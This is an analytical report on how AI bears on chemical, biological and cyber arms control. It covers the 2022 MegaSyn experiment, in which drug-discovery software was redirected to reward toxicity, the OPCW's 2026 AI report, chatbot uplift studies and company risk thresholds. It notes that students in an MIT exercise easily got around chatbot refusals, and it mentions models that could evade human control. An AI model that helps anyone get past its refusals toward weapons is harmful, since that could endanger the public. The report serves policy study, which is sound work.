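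The two-step structure did not solve the problem, because researchers also need the controlled tools. Programs that automatically find flaws and show how an attacker could exploit them help defenders decide what to fix first. Bratus and colleagues proposed controlling software that secretly sends a user's data elsewhere, because surveillance requires this and most security research does not.

The US Commerce Department's draft rule of May 2015 went further than many had expected. It might have required researchers to get a licence before sending an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) abroad or sharing it with a foreign colleague in the United States. The department received almost 300 comments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021). Many warned that the rule could cripple legitimate research and burden ordinary business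 with licences. The department dropped the draft and went back to Wassenaar to change the text of the control.

The first attempt, in 2016, mostly failed because other members objected. In December 2017 the members agreed on three main changes. They narrowed the controls on equipment and software to items designed for "command and control" of intrusion software. They also exempted products that only provide basic updates, and technology that people exchange to report flaws or respond to attacks. Bauer, Brockmann and colleagues note in *The export control regimes* that experts on reporting flaws broadly welcomed the result. Hinck, however, thought that the basic definition might still catch legitimate tools.

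The United States did not put the revised controls into effect until January 2022, more than eight years after the original decision. Its rule allows exports to most countries without a licence, with tighter limits for some governments and destinations. The exemption doesn't apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a computer system without the owner's permission. The rule therefore depends partly on intended use, as the bans on chemical and biological weapons do. It doesn't cover openly published software.

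It is hard to show that the controls did much to stop the trade. The European Union had them from 2015, but reports continued of European companies selling surveillance tools to Middle Eastern governments. The Stimson Center's *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control* concludes that governments should regulate behaviour and outcomes instead of technologies, whose definitions soon go out of date. That would spare researchers, but governments would mostly act after someone had misused a tool, whereas licensing lets them refuse a sale beforehand.

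### Science reviews and the first reports on AI

AI entered discussions of chemical weapons slowly and with little argument. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board follows new research and advises the director-general. In 2012 it drew attention to the growing databases of chemicals, particularly chemicals that affect living things, and to the wider sharing of data. Models that predict toxicity learn from such data, though the board did not treat this as an AI problem.

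The board discussed uses of AI at a 2017 workshop in Brazil that was mainly about how new technology could help carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its 2018 report to the treaty's review conference had a section on big data, informatics and AI. The board's advice, as quoted by the OPCW, was to "continue to assess developments" in these fields. The board proposed no new controls and did not examine the subject in more depth until 2022.

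In 2017 the members of the Australia Group, an export control forum, agreed to raise awareness of emerging technologies and of the "potential exploitation of the cyber sphere" in connection with chemical and biological weapons, according to Bauer and colleagues. This was an early sign that officials were starting to consider cyber risks and chemical and biological weapons together, though it was only one item in a long list of plans.

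The BWC had no scientific body of its own, so its members were less well equipped to follow such changes. Article XII requires members to take account of new science when they review the treaty, roughly every five years. They discussed science at annual meetings from 2012 to 2015. In 2018 they began a separate series of expert meetings on it, with genome editing as the first special topic. But these meetings could not take decisions.

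Researchers outside government made the connection to AI more directly. In February 2018, 26 of them, led by Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin, published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They came from universities, research institutes, civil society groups and the AI company OpenAI. They considered AI technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. They expected it to make existing attacks cheaper and therefore more common, to enable new kinds of attack, and to make attacks more effective, better targeted and harder to trace.

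Their reasoning was clearest on cyber operations. A criminal trying to trick people into giving up their passwords had to choose between sending a crude message to thousands and writing a convincing one for each of a few. AI could write a convincing message for everyone. The group also predicted that AI would find and exploit software flaws, and it discussed drone attacks and fake political videos. Although the forecast rested largely on expert judgement and early research, its predictions about hacking have held up well. However, AI became good at finding flaws mostly after the five years it covered.

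The 2018 report treated biology mainly as a field that AI researchers could learn from, because biologists had already spent years arguing about whether to publish dangerous results. It suggested that AI developers might assess risks before publication, or let people use a system through a central service without giving them the system itself. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for almost nine months because of concerns about misuse.

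SIPRI took up biological weapons in *Bio Plus X* (2019), by Kolja Brockmann, Sibylle Bauer and Vincent Boulanin. They expected the combination of biology with AI, robotics and 3D printing to make biological weapons easier to develop, produce or deliver. AI could speed up the analysis of biological data, for example, and robots could take over some laboratory work. They also warned that export controls would be harder to enforce as more of the relevant knowledge crossed borders in digital files, and that the BWC had no good way to keep up with the technology.

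Both reports mostly described AI as a tool for experts or a way to automate particular tasks. They contained little about the risk that a general-purpose chatbot could guide a beginner through making a weapon, which became the main concern about AI and biological weapons a few years later.

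## Chemical weapons, from a 2022 experiment to the OPCW's 2026 report

In 2022 researchers showed how easily software for finding medicines could search for poisons instead. They did the work for Spiez CONVERGENCE, a conference series that Switzerland started in 2014 to follow how advances in chemistry and biology affect the chemical and biological weapons treaties, according to *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*. The work began as a thought experiment and became a computational proof, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022).

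Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues published the result in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). Two of the four researchers, Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins, worked for Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company whose MegaSyn program designs molecules that might become drugs.

### How the experiment worked

Programs of this kind have two parts. A generator learns from known molecules how atoms usually fit together and proposes new molecules that look chemically plausible. Predictors trained on past test results then score each proposal. The scores guide the next round, and after many rounds the proposed molecules score much better than the first ones.

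The drug-discovery program normally rewards molecules for their predicted effect on a disease and penalizes them for predicted toxicity. Urbina and colleagues made it reward toxicity instead. They also asked for molecules similar to a known nerve agent, without entering its exact structure, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. In under six hours, the program proposed tens of thousands of molecules. These included known chemical warfare agents and new structures with higher predicted toxicity, according to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computer methods in cancer research.

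The company had already used MegaSyn to look for medicines that act on the same target in the body as that nerve agent. Scientific American notes that the test closely resembled this routine work. A rule against software that can design poisons would therefore also restrict people who use the same technique for good reasons, which is the problem security researchers found in the Wassenaar Arrangement's controls on intrusion software.

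### What the experiment did not show

Nobody made or tested any of the molecules, so their toxicity remains a prediction. Such predictions can be good on average. The OPCW's scientific advisers cite one method whose balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on toxic and harmless chemicals) was 87% across nine kinds of toxicity test. Repeated animal tests gave the same result only 81% of the time.

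An average like this is a poor guide to how well a search finds rare, extreme poisons. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 candidate molecules are extremely poisonous, and that a predictor classifies 87% of each kind correctly. It would flag 87 of the 100 poisons, but also 1,287 of the other 9,900 molecules, so only about 6% of the flagged molecules would be extremely poisonous. A generator that looks for the highest scores also tends to pick molecules whose toxicity the predictor overestimates. The known warfare agents among the results suggest that the search was moving toward highly toxic molecules, but they don't confirm the toxicity of any new one.

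The experiment also did not show that anyone could make the new molecules, store them or use them as weapons, but its finding is still serious. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* fairly concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect a design program and how many candidates it would produce, not that the candidates were poisonous.

Some readers thought the reaction to the paper was overblown. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) calls the idea of AI inventing chemical warfare agents an "unreasonable spectre", and adds that the world already has enough such agents. He has a point, because the difficulty lies in making the weapon, and an attacker with a known agent to copy gains little from a longer list of candidates. But a new poison's main advantage would be that it is harder to notice, since it might be missing from the Chemical Weapons Convention's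 schedules and from the reference libraries that detectors use.

How much that advantage is worth depends on who the attacker is. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, a paper on limiting access to the data that such models learn from, distinguishes three groups:

- ordinary people without special knowledge or equipment;
- committed small groups with some laboratory access, such as Aum Shinrikyo, which made a nerve agent and released it in the Tokyo subway in 1995;
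- states, which can recruit experts and spend years on the work.

Ordinary people could do little with a new molecular structure, and the paper warns that states may be able to rebuild the missing data and models themselves. Restricting data therefore seems most useful against small, committed groups.

Urbina and colleagues withheld operational details when they published. Hendrix reports in *Researchers warn AI for drug discovery could make biochemical weapons* that they proposed more ethics training for science and computing students, and a code of conduct under which companies would train employees, secure their technology and prevent misuse. Lentzos told Scientific American that the research could be a useful starting point for policy.

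### How the OPCW took up AI

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board held a two-day workshop on AI in chemistry in June 2022, three months after the paper appeared. In a report to the treaty's 2023 review conference, the board advised the OPCW to watch AI-assisted chemistry closely and to consider its opportunities as well as its risks. The director-general replied that the proliferation of AI had been "particularly striking", apparently meaning the rapid spread of the technology in general.

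In April 2024 the director-general invited ten outside experts to The Hague for two days to discuss what AI could do in chemistry and where it was heading. In June he gave the keynote address at a German foreign ministry conference in Berlin on AI and weapons of mass destruction. According to the OPCW, he called for continuous discussion to make sure AI strengthened international arms control instead of undermining it. In July he announced a temporary working group on AI.

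Morocco and the OPCW held a larger conference in Rabat in October 2024, with 190 participants from 46 member states. MAP, the Moroccan news agency, called it the first global conference on using AI to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Moroccan minister who opened it with the OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, wanted governments to understand the risks better and to find ways AI could strengthen the treaty. The 2024 meetings also showed that some members had advanced AI and good data systems, while others lacked the staff, money and rules to protect sensitive information.

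The working group had 15 members from 14 countries and a mandate for 2025. Catharina Müller-Buschbaum of the advisory board chaired it, with Hajar Mousannif as vice-chair. It met in The Hague in April and September, and in Shanghai in June, at a centre for AI cooperation among the BRICS group of emerging economies. The European Union and the United States funded the group's work, and China hosted the Shanghai meeting. This degree of cooperation on AI and weapons was unusual, and may have been possible because the group's task was scientific and its advice was not binding.

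The group heard 26 presentations and agreed on all its findings by consensus. Its report came out in March 2026.

### Software that plans a synthesis

The OPCW working group was more concerned about AI's use in making chemicals than in inventing them. Synthesis-planning software, which learns from large databases of past reactions, can suggest a route and help choose the ingredients and conditions for each step. The group concludes that the software can reduce the time and expertise this work takes.

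Newer AI agents can connect these tasks. A user sets a broad goal, and the agent tries several approaches in parallel, evaluates them and continues with little guidance. The group describes this as a change from tools that answer single questions to systems that manage a whole workflow.

The group reported no case of anyone using such software to make a chemical weapon. It relied mostly on scientific reviews and expert presentations, not tests with people of different skill levels. Such evidence supports the claim that some barriers are falling but does not show by how much.

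### Automated laboratories as a compliance problem

Cloud laboratories make the physical signs that governments have traditionally relied on less useful, because the provider's purchase records contain little information about who wants the product. The treaty's routine inspections would not solve this problem, since a laboratory built for experiments would normally make too little of any unscheduled chemical to be subject to inspection. The small scale also limits the harm one order could do.

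The customer, the software company and the laboratory may also be in different countries, so each government might see only part of the project. A SIPRI paper cited by the working group warns that cloud laboratories can transfer materials and technical knowledge across borders, which complicates export controls. In a self-driving laboratory, fewer trained people may see the work and be able to question it.

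Automation can also help the authorities. A cloud laboratory can log who ordered each experiment and what the machines did, which is more than most ordinary laboratories record. The OPCW group cites a review of self-driving laboratories which found that the security concerns appeared manageable if people remain accountable for the work and the systems are well protected against intruders. Cost, safety concerns and disputes over intellectual property could all affect how fast these systems spread.

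The group recommended that the OPCW formally monitor the technology, talk regularly to developers, carry out technical assessments and run exercises based on real uses. It did not propose that OPCW inspectors visit cloud laboratories. These recommendations are cautious, but the OPCW would need a clearer idea of what to look for before it could design useful inspections.

### Signs of misuse and a list of vendors

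If purchases reveal less, the remaining clues may be in how people use the software. The working group recommended that the OPCW develop a list of warning signs to help national authorities recognise misuse, possibly through workshops with experts from member states. It suggested four:

- someone acquires or makes scheduled chemicals, other toxic chemicals or new relatives of them without a legitimate reason;
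- someone makes unusual requests on a synthesis-planning platform;
- someone uses an anonymous connection for sensitive requests;
- someone rapidly develops new ingredients or intermediate products without an obvious commercial or research purpose.

The list covers accidents and ignorance as well as malice. A chemist might, for example, design something dangerous without realising it.

Only the first sign involves chemicals that an inspector might find. The others depend largely on records held by private companies, and a program that runs on the user's own computer may leave no record with anyone else. False alarms are also likely, because drug companies often study toxic molecules, develop new ones quickly, and have good commercial reasons for secrecy. The routine work at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals might have looked suspicious to an outsider. The signs would be more useful for deciding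 when to ask questions than for proving wrongdoing.

The working group also wanted the OPCW's permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, to keep an up-to-date list of companies and projects that offer synthesis-planning software. The list would show how people access each tool and what safeguards it has, with special attention to tools that anyone can use without an identity check. The Secretariat would then contact the vendors, explain the risks and encourage better practice. The group's suggestions for vendors include filters that block requests for prohibited chemicals, and "red-flag" tests before release to find out whether a model could seriously help someone with harmful aims.

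The OPCW cannot require any of this. Careful companies are the most likely to cooperate, but the most worrying tools may be open-source projects that no company runs. A list of tools that lack identity checks would also interest people who want to avoid such checks, so the Secretariat would have to control who sees it.

The group also recommended partnerships with AI developers, chemists and scientific journals. The OPCW has done similar work before, including The Hague Ethical Guidelines for responsible chemistry. Journals could help decide how much detail to publish about a dangerous capability, which Urbina and colleagues had to decide for themselves.

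### AI for declarations and detection

The working group's most developed plan concerned the declarations that states make about their chemical industries. According to the OPCW, about 90 member states submit them, in six languages, and nearly a third of these states use non-standard formats, including handwritten pages. Declarations range from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. Staff type in much of the information by hand, and large paper archives have still not been digitised.

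The group proposed software that would turn every declaration, old and new, into a searchable database and check for inconsistencies between countries. For example, if one state reports exporting 50 tonnes of a scheduled chemical and the buyer reports importing 30, someone should find out why. Such mismatches, which may be innocent mistakes, are currently hard to find.

The proposal follows the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities and has begun using AI to process reports from states. The IAEA keeps every document as the state submitted it, errors included, and leaves all decisions to people. The group wanted the same rules at the OPCW, on computers with no connection to outside networks, because member states hand over confidential commercial information. It also wanted a record of every step, so that staff could tell whether a mistake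 came from the software or from a person. Without that record, a state accused of a violation could blame the software. The group advised starting with a small pilot.

AI could aid detection by helping to identify chemicals that nobody has measured. Chemists identify a substance by its spectrum, a pattern that an instrument records when, for example, it breaks molecules apart or shines light through a sample. Software compares the pattern with a library of known substances, so a new poison may produce no match. AI models can predict the spectra of molecules that nobody has made, which would extend the library, or work backwards from a spectrum to a likely structure. The OPCW has an immediate use for this because states added four entries to Schedule 1 in 2020, and little public information exists about those chemicals.

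AI can also combine readings from several sensors. If two sensors each give a false alarm 5% of the time, for unrelated reasons, both will do so at once only 0.25% of the time. But if each detects 90% of real releases, both will detect only 81% of them, so requiring the sensors to agree would miss more attacks than relying on one. Better software weighs the readings according to conditions such as humidity, which affects some sensors more than others.

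A predicted spectrum is weaker evidence than a measured one, and a misidentification could lead to a false accusation against a state. So the group wanted the OPCW's designated laboratories to help test such models against reference standards before inspectors rely on them.

### How the 16 recommendations divide

The working group made more recommendations for using AI than for preventing its misuse, though it sorted them by area of work, such as outreach or verification, rather than by purpose.

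| Main purpose | Recommendations | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent misuse | Follow automated laboratories; list software vendors; build partnerships with developers, chemists and journals; list signs of misuse | 4 |
| Use AI at the OPCW | Process declarations; find other uses in verification; improve detection; hire AI specialists; train staff in virtual reality; simulate chemical plants and accidents; build a secure chatbot | 7 |
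| Use AI to look for threats | Search for dangerous chemicals and production routes that current controls miss | 1 |
| Both risk and opportunity | Keep monitoring AI; work with other organisations; train member states; pair states with advanced AI with those that have less | 4 |

The emphasis on using AI is partly practical, because the OPCW can improve its own databases and training without new legal powers but has no legal powers over AI companies. None of the recommendations would require states to license AI models, accept new inspections or change the schedules.

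The proposal to look for threats resembles the 2022 experiment but has a defensive purpose. It could help the OPCW prepare detectors and protective equipment before anyone uses a new agent, and might lead to additions to the schedules. But the results would amount to a collection of possible weapons and ways to make them, so the OPCW would have to guard them closely.

Helping poorer members involves a similar tension. The group proposed a central store of anonymised data that all member states could use to develop AI for treaty-related purposes. This would narrow the gap between members, but *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* considers how withholding some data could prevent misuse. Doing both would require someone to decide which data are too dangerous to share.

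The recommendations are advisory. A presentation by Hotchkiss and Mousannif in *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* describes the group's assessment as purely scientific and technical, with political considerations left to the director-general and the member states.

### What member states did with the report

Governments had welcomed the work before it was finished. The Republic of Korea's *Agenda Item 21* (2025), a statement to the members' annual conference that November, praised the advisory board's attention to AI and stressed the technology's "dual nature". Kiyaei and Roul's *NGO Statement on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Chemical Weapons* (2025) asked the same conference for proactive measures against threats from AI.

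In March 2026, the month of the report, the European Union (2026) told the OPCW's Executive Council that it welcomed the board's and the Secretariat's efforts to map AI's risks and opportunities. Thirteen other countries, including Norway and Ukraine, joined the statement.

The member states met again in The Hague in November 2026, under a new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior. Older disputes still took up some of their attention. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that more than 100 representatives from over 40 countries attended a Chinese event about the chemical weapons Japan abandoned in China during the Second World War. China said Japan had missed four deadlines for destroying them and might miss a fifth in 2027.

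Public statements don't show whether the November conference made any decision on the AI report. Even without a decision, the Secretariat could probably begin some of the work, such as following new technology or talking to vendors. Hiring data scientists and building a system for declarations would cost more, and the member states control the budget.

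## Chatbots and the first AI summits, 2023 and 2024

Before chatbots, most of the AI that worried weapons experts was specialist software such as MegaSyn, which required some knowledge of chemistry or biology to use. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months millions of people were using it to get answers in ordinary language on almost any subject. The concern shifted to chatbots, which anyone could open in a web browser.

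Unlike a search engine, a chatbot can point out things the user didn't know to ask about, according to *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023). One of the paper's examples is Aum Shinrikyo, whose chief biologist may have misunderstood a basic fact about the weapon he was trying to make, despite a doctorate in virology. The paper left open whether the chatbots of 2023 taught users more effectively than a search engine, and several teams soon tested this.

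### The first tests

In a 2023 classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, people without a scientific background spent an hour asking chatbots for help causing a pandemic. They worked in three groups of three or four, using GPT-4 and several other models. Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) report in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* that the chatbots suggested four viruses and gave advice on getting materials and finding skilled help. The models seldom refused, and the groups easily got round the refusals.

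Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots would make a pandemic agent widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified one. They also acknowledged that the models could not yet guide a beginner through the whole process, and that none of the four viruses was especially likely to cause a pandemic. They proposed "nonproliferation measures": outside experts would test models before release, DNA suppliers would screen every order, and developers would leave the most dangerous papers out of the training data. The team estimated that those papers made up less than 1% of PubMed, a large medical database.

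The exercise had no control group, which Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) criticise in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. Nobody knows how far the students would have got in an hour with a search engine alone. They could also run searches on their own devices, which makes it even harder to tell what the chatbots added.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) makes the same point about research on misuse in general. It argues that the important measure is marginal risk, which is much the same idea as uplift. A chatbot that repeats facts from Wikipedia adds little risk, however alarming the facts are. The paper examined seven studies of misuse, on subjects from fraud to biological weapons, and found the analysis of risk incomplete in six. Those six studies could not show on their own that open-weight models had increased the danger, though the gaps did not make them wrong.

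In January 2024 RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), which reports a test with a control group. Twelve teams of three played attackers. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to plan a biological attack in one of four invented scenarios, such as a doomsday cult seeking a global catastrophe. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two had the internet and a chatbot. RAND used two chatbots from the summer of 2023 and did not name them.

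Eight experts scored the plans from 1 to 9, four for biological feasibility and four for operational feasibility. RAND combined the two scores by taking the square root of their product, so that a high score on one could not fully make up for a low score on the other. One plan, for example, scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gave it a combined score of √(1.25 × 4.50), or 2.37, compared with an ordinary average of 2.88.

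The teams with chatbots averaged 3.30, slightly below the average of 3.52 for teams with only the internet. If chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. None of the plans was good enough to work.

The results of three additional teams, all with chatbots, showed how much a team's members mattered. Two teams with little experience of biology or chatbots came last and third from last among the 15. The third, a team of chatbot experts, came first with a score of 5.24, but Mouton and colleagues attributed its high biology score mainly to careful reading of published research. Its plan also did not go through the full review, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

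OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), published the same month, describes a larger trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group, chosen at random, had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Participants worked alone for up to five hours on five written tasks, which covered the stages from choosing an agent to releasing it. The biologists with GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. The graders did not know which answers came from people with the model.

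GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points out of 10 among the biologists and by 0.25 among the students. Completeness scores rose by 0.82 and 0.41. OpenAI judged that none of these differences was statistically significant and that the model gave "at most a mild uplift". The larger gain among biologists fits the argument that AI helps trained people most, but the biologists also used a version of the model that did not refuse requests.

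In 2024 Anthropic reported a "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but published few details of the test. Peppin and colleagues point out that one consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, took part in the RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic tests, so the three tests were not fully independent.

### Why the results did not settle the matter

RAND's study found no significant difference, but its main comparison had only 12 teams, which may have been too few to detect one. The published scores give a rough 95% confidence interval from 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better, on a scale where most plans scored between 2 and 5. A very large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible.

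OpenAI's statistics caused more argument. With five measures, five tasks and two groups of people, the study made 50 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold two or three would look significant by chance. OpenAI therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, lowering it here from 5% to 0.1%.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and emeritus professor at New York University, objected that the study had one main question, whether the model made people more accurate, and so needed no such correction. According to a footnote in the study, a single test of total accuracy would have given a significant result. Marcus seems right, though choosing the test after seeing the results is also risky.

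He was less convincing when he cited a task that four of 25 biologists completed with GPT-4, compared with one of 25 without it. If the model had made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur by chance about one time in six.

OpenAI itself warned against relying on statistical significance. The usual methods guard against false alarms, but in tests for dangerous models, a missed warning could do far more harm than a false one. The company also did not know how large an increase in the scores would mean a real increase in danger.

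Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, criticised the scoring. Participants who missed an early step got no credit for later steps they got right, so the scores could hide partial help from the model. He also thought both organisations had overstated their conclusions, since they had tested planning and searching for information, not making a weapon.

Safeguards may have affected the RAND result too. One of the study's chatbots refused so many questions that the teams went back to web searches. An attacker with a model that did not refuse might have done better, and newer models might help more. Mouton and colleagues did not measure how far the 2023 models were from being useful to an attacker.

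Still, there were good reasons to doubt that a lack of information was the main obstacle to biological attacks. The RAND study cites a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, of which only 36 used a biological weapon, and most of those 36 killed nobody. OpenAI's staff found dangerous instructions online more easily than they had expected, yet biological terrorism had remained rare. Peppin and colleagues, whose lead author worked for the AI company Cohere, concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk and that research should examine every stage of an attack. The tests support only the conclusion that the chatbots of 2023 gave little help with written plans. Later studies tested newer models and work in real laboratories.

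### How three dangers became one policy category

Governments acted before RAND and OpenAI had published these results. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on AI. It introduced the legal category of a "dual-use foundation model", a general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security. Examples included models that made it much easier for non-experts to develop or use CBRN weapons, models that enabled powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and models that could evade human control.

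Diplomats dealt with chemical, biological and cyber weapons through separate treaties, experts and UN meetings, but one AI model could contribute to the spread of all three. So it made sense for a government trying to regulate AI to ask the developer for one set of tests.

The order required companies to tell the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to share their safety test results with it, though they did not have to publish those results. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

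Also on 30 October 2023, the G7 group of wealthy democracies issued the voluntary *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published. Information Age reported that the code asks companies to consider CBRN risks, including the chance that AI will lower the barriers to weapons development for non-state actors. The code also lists offensive cyber capabilities among the risks to consider.

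Two days later Britain opened the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They were "especially concerned" about risks in "cybersecurity and biotechnology". They did not mention chemical weapons or non-state actors, and referred to misuse only in general terms, as "intentional misuse".

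On the summit's second day, a smaller group of ten countries, the European Union and leading AI companies met without China. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records their agreement that models should be tested for threats to national security both before and after release. Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to carry out such tests.

South Korea and Britain held the second summit in Seoul in May 2024. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union adopted a more specific statement, which the Australian government reproduces in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They recognised that a model would pose a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or their means of delivery.

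| Text | Chemical and biological weapons | Cyber | Non-state actors | What it required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | All CBRN weapons | Automated attacks | "Non-experts" | Developers of the largest models had to report test results, until January 2025 |
| G7 code, October 2023 | All CBRN weapons | Offensive capabilities | Yes | Nothing; voluntary guidance for developers |
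| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Only "biotechnology" | "Cybersecurity" | No | Nothing binding; states promised to cooperate |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Both, with means of delivery | No | Yes | Nothing binding; states planned to propose risk thresholds |
| Company commitments, May 2024 | No weapon named | Only protection of the companies' own models | No | Companies promised to set and publish their own thresholds |

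Of these texts, only the American order created legal duties for companies, and it lasted less than 15 months. It applied only to companies under American jurisdiction, though these included most of the leading developers at the time.

The wording of the Seoul statement is close to that of the existing treaties. The ministers affirmed the importance of acting consistently with the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention and Resolution 1540. This tied the discussion of AI to law that already bound their governments, but added no new duty. The ministers did not explain how much help from a model would count as meaningful, a question OpenAI had been unable to answer in January.

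The Seoul ministers did not include cyber operations in their list of severe risks and gave no reason. They may have had no ban to cite comparable to those on chemical and biological weapons, since many of their own governments conduct such operations. China took part in the Seoul discussions, but the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* does not list it as a signatory.

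### Company thresholds in place of rules between states

The idea of setting limits in advance came from AI developers and researchers. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied its safeguards to what its models could do, with levels loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published a similar policy in May 2024.

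At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to adopt such policies. They included Chinese, Korean, French and Emirati companies as well as the main American ones. The text is in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), from AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. More organisations had joined by February 2025.

A company under these commitments first sets a threshold, the level of risk it would consider intolerable without further safeguards. For biological weapons, the threshold might be a model's ability to help a beginner make one. The company then tests each new model before release, and during training where appropriate, to see how close it is to the threshold. If the model reaches it, the company must add safeguards that bring the risk back down, such as filters on dangerous questions or better protection against theft. If no safeguards are good enough, the company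 promises not to develop or release the model.

METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared company policies and found similar promises to secure trained parameters against theft, prevent misuse and stop development if safeguards were not enough. The policies affected companies' decisions. In 2025 OpenAI classed its ChatGPT Agent as having "High capability" in biology, as NTI's *Risky Business* reports, and other developers reached similar thresholds.

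These policies came to serve some of the same purposes as arms-control rules between states. They define a dangerous capability, require somebody to check for it and specify a response. A company can adopt one in months, and its staff know the model better than any outside inspector could.

The commitments differ greatly from a treaty, however. Each company chooses its own threshold and usually decides whether a model has crossed it. It may later change its policy if it publicly explains why. The commitments contain no penalties and do not let rivals or governments demand inspections. The companies agreed that their thresholds should align with international agreements their home governments had joined. But the treaties on chemical and biological weapons set no limit on an AI model's capabilities, so the companies had little to align with.

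The tests are another weak point, because a threshold such as "meaningful help to a beginner" only works if a company can tell when a model has reached it, and the early studies had shown how hard that was. A company that expects to lose money from a delay also has a reason to interpret doubtful results as showing that its model is below the threshold. But a company that wants to avoid blame for a disaster may set its threshold low, especially if it can add safeguards and still release the model.

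The Seoul ministers planned for governments to work with companies and researchers on shared thresholds and to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France.

### Paris, New Delhi and the International AI Safety Report

The next summit, France's AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, did not produce those shared thresholds. It focused mostly on investment, jobs, energy use and wider access to AI. About 60 countries, including China and India, endorsed a final statement that did not mention chemical or biological weapons. US Vice President JD Vance told the audience he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety.

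The United States and Britain did not sign the Paris statement. The US government objected to heavy regulation, while the British government said the text did not adequately address the harder questions about national security. Within days Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, with chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks among its priorities. Governments continued to work on these risks, but much of that work now took place in specialist institutes rather than through summit statements.

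India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that dealt mainly with access to AI, skills and economic development. AI companies also made new voluntary commitments, which covered data on how people use AI and tests in more languages. The wider agenda gave countries without large AI companies more reason to take part but left less room for security.

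The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley, continued to cover the risks of chemical, biological and cyber weapons. Experts published an interim version before the Seoul summit, a first full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi meeting. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. The report assesses evidence but does not recommend policies, so governments can accept its findings without committing to any particular rule.

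The 2026 report found that criminals and state-backed groups were already using AI in cyber operations, and that it was uncertain whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. It considered chemical and biological weapons together and stressed the uncertainty about how much models' laboratory advice helps in practice.

According to the report, several developers added stronger safeguards to models before releasing them in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help. In January 2024, OpenAI had treated a similar lack of clear evidence as a reason for more research.

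## Evidence on biological weapons, 2025 and 2026

The evidence that changed minds in 2025 began with the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of written questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. The American nonprofit SecureBio and its partners published it in April. The best model outscored 94% of expert virologists, even in the experts' own specialities (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). METR (2026) identifies the model as OpenAI's o3, which was new then and about 20 months old by December 2026.

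The experts averaged only about 22%, partly because of the format. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every correct statement and no others. Someone guessing at random would succeed about once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten. The experts could look things up, but had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not ask colleagues or use AI. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, says they scored 21.1% on the questions without images, so images do not explain the low scores.

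### What Anthropic and OpenAI claimed

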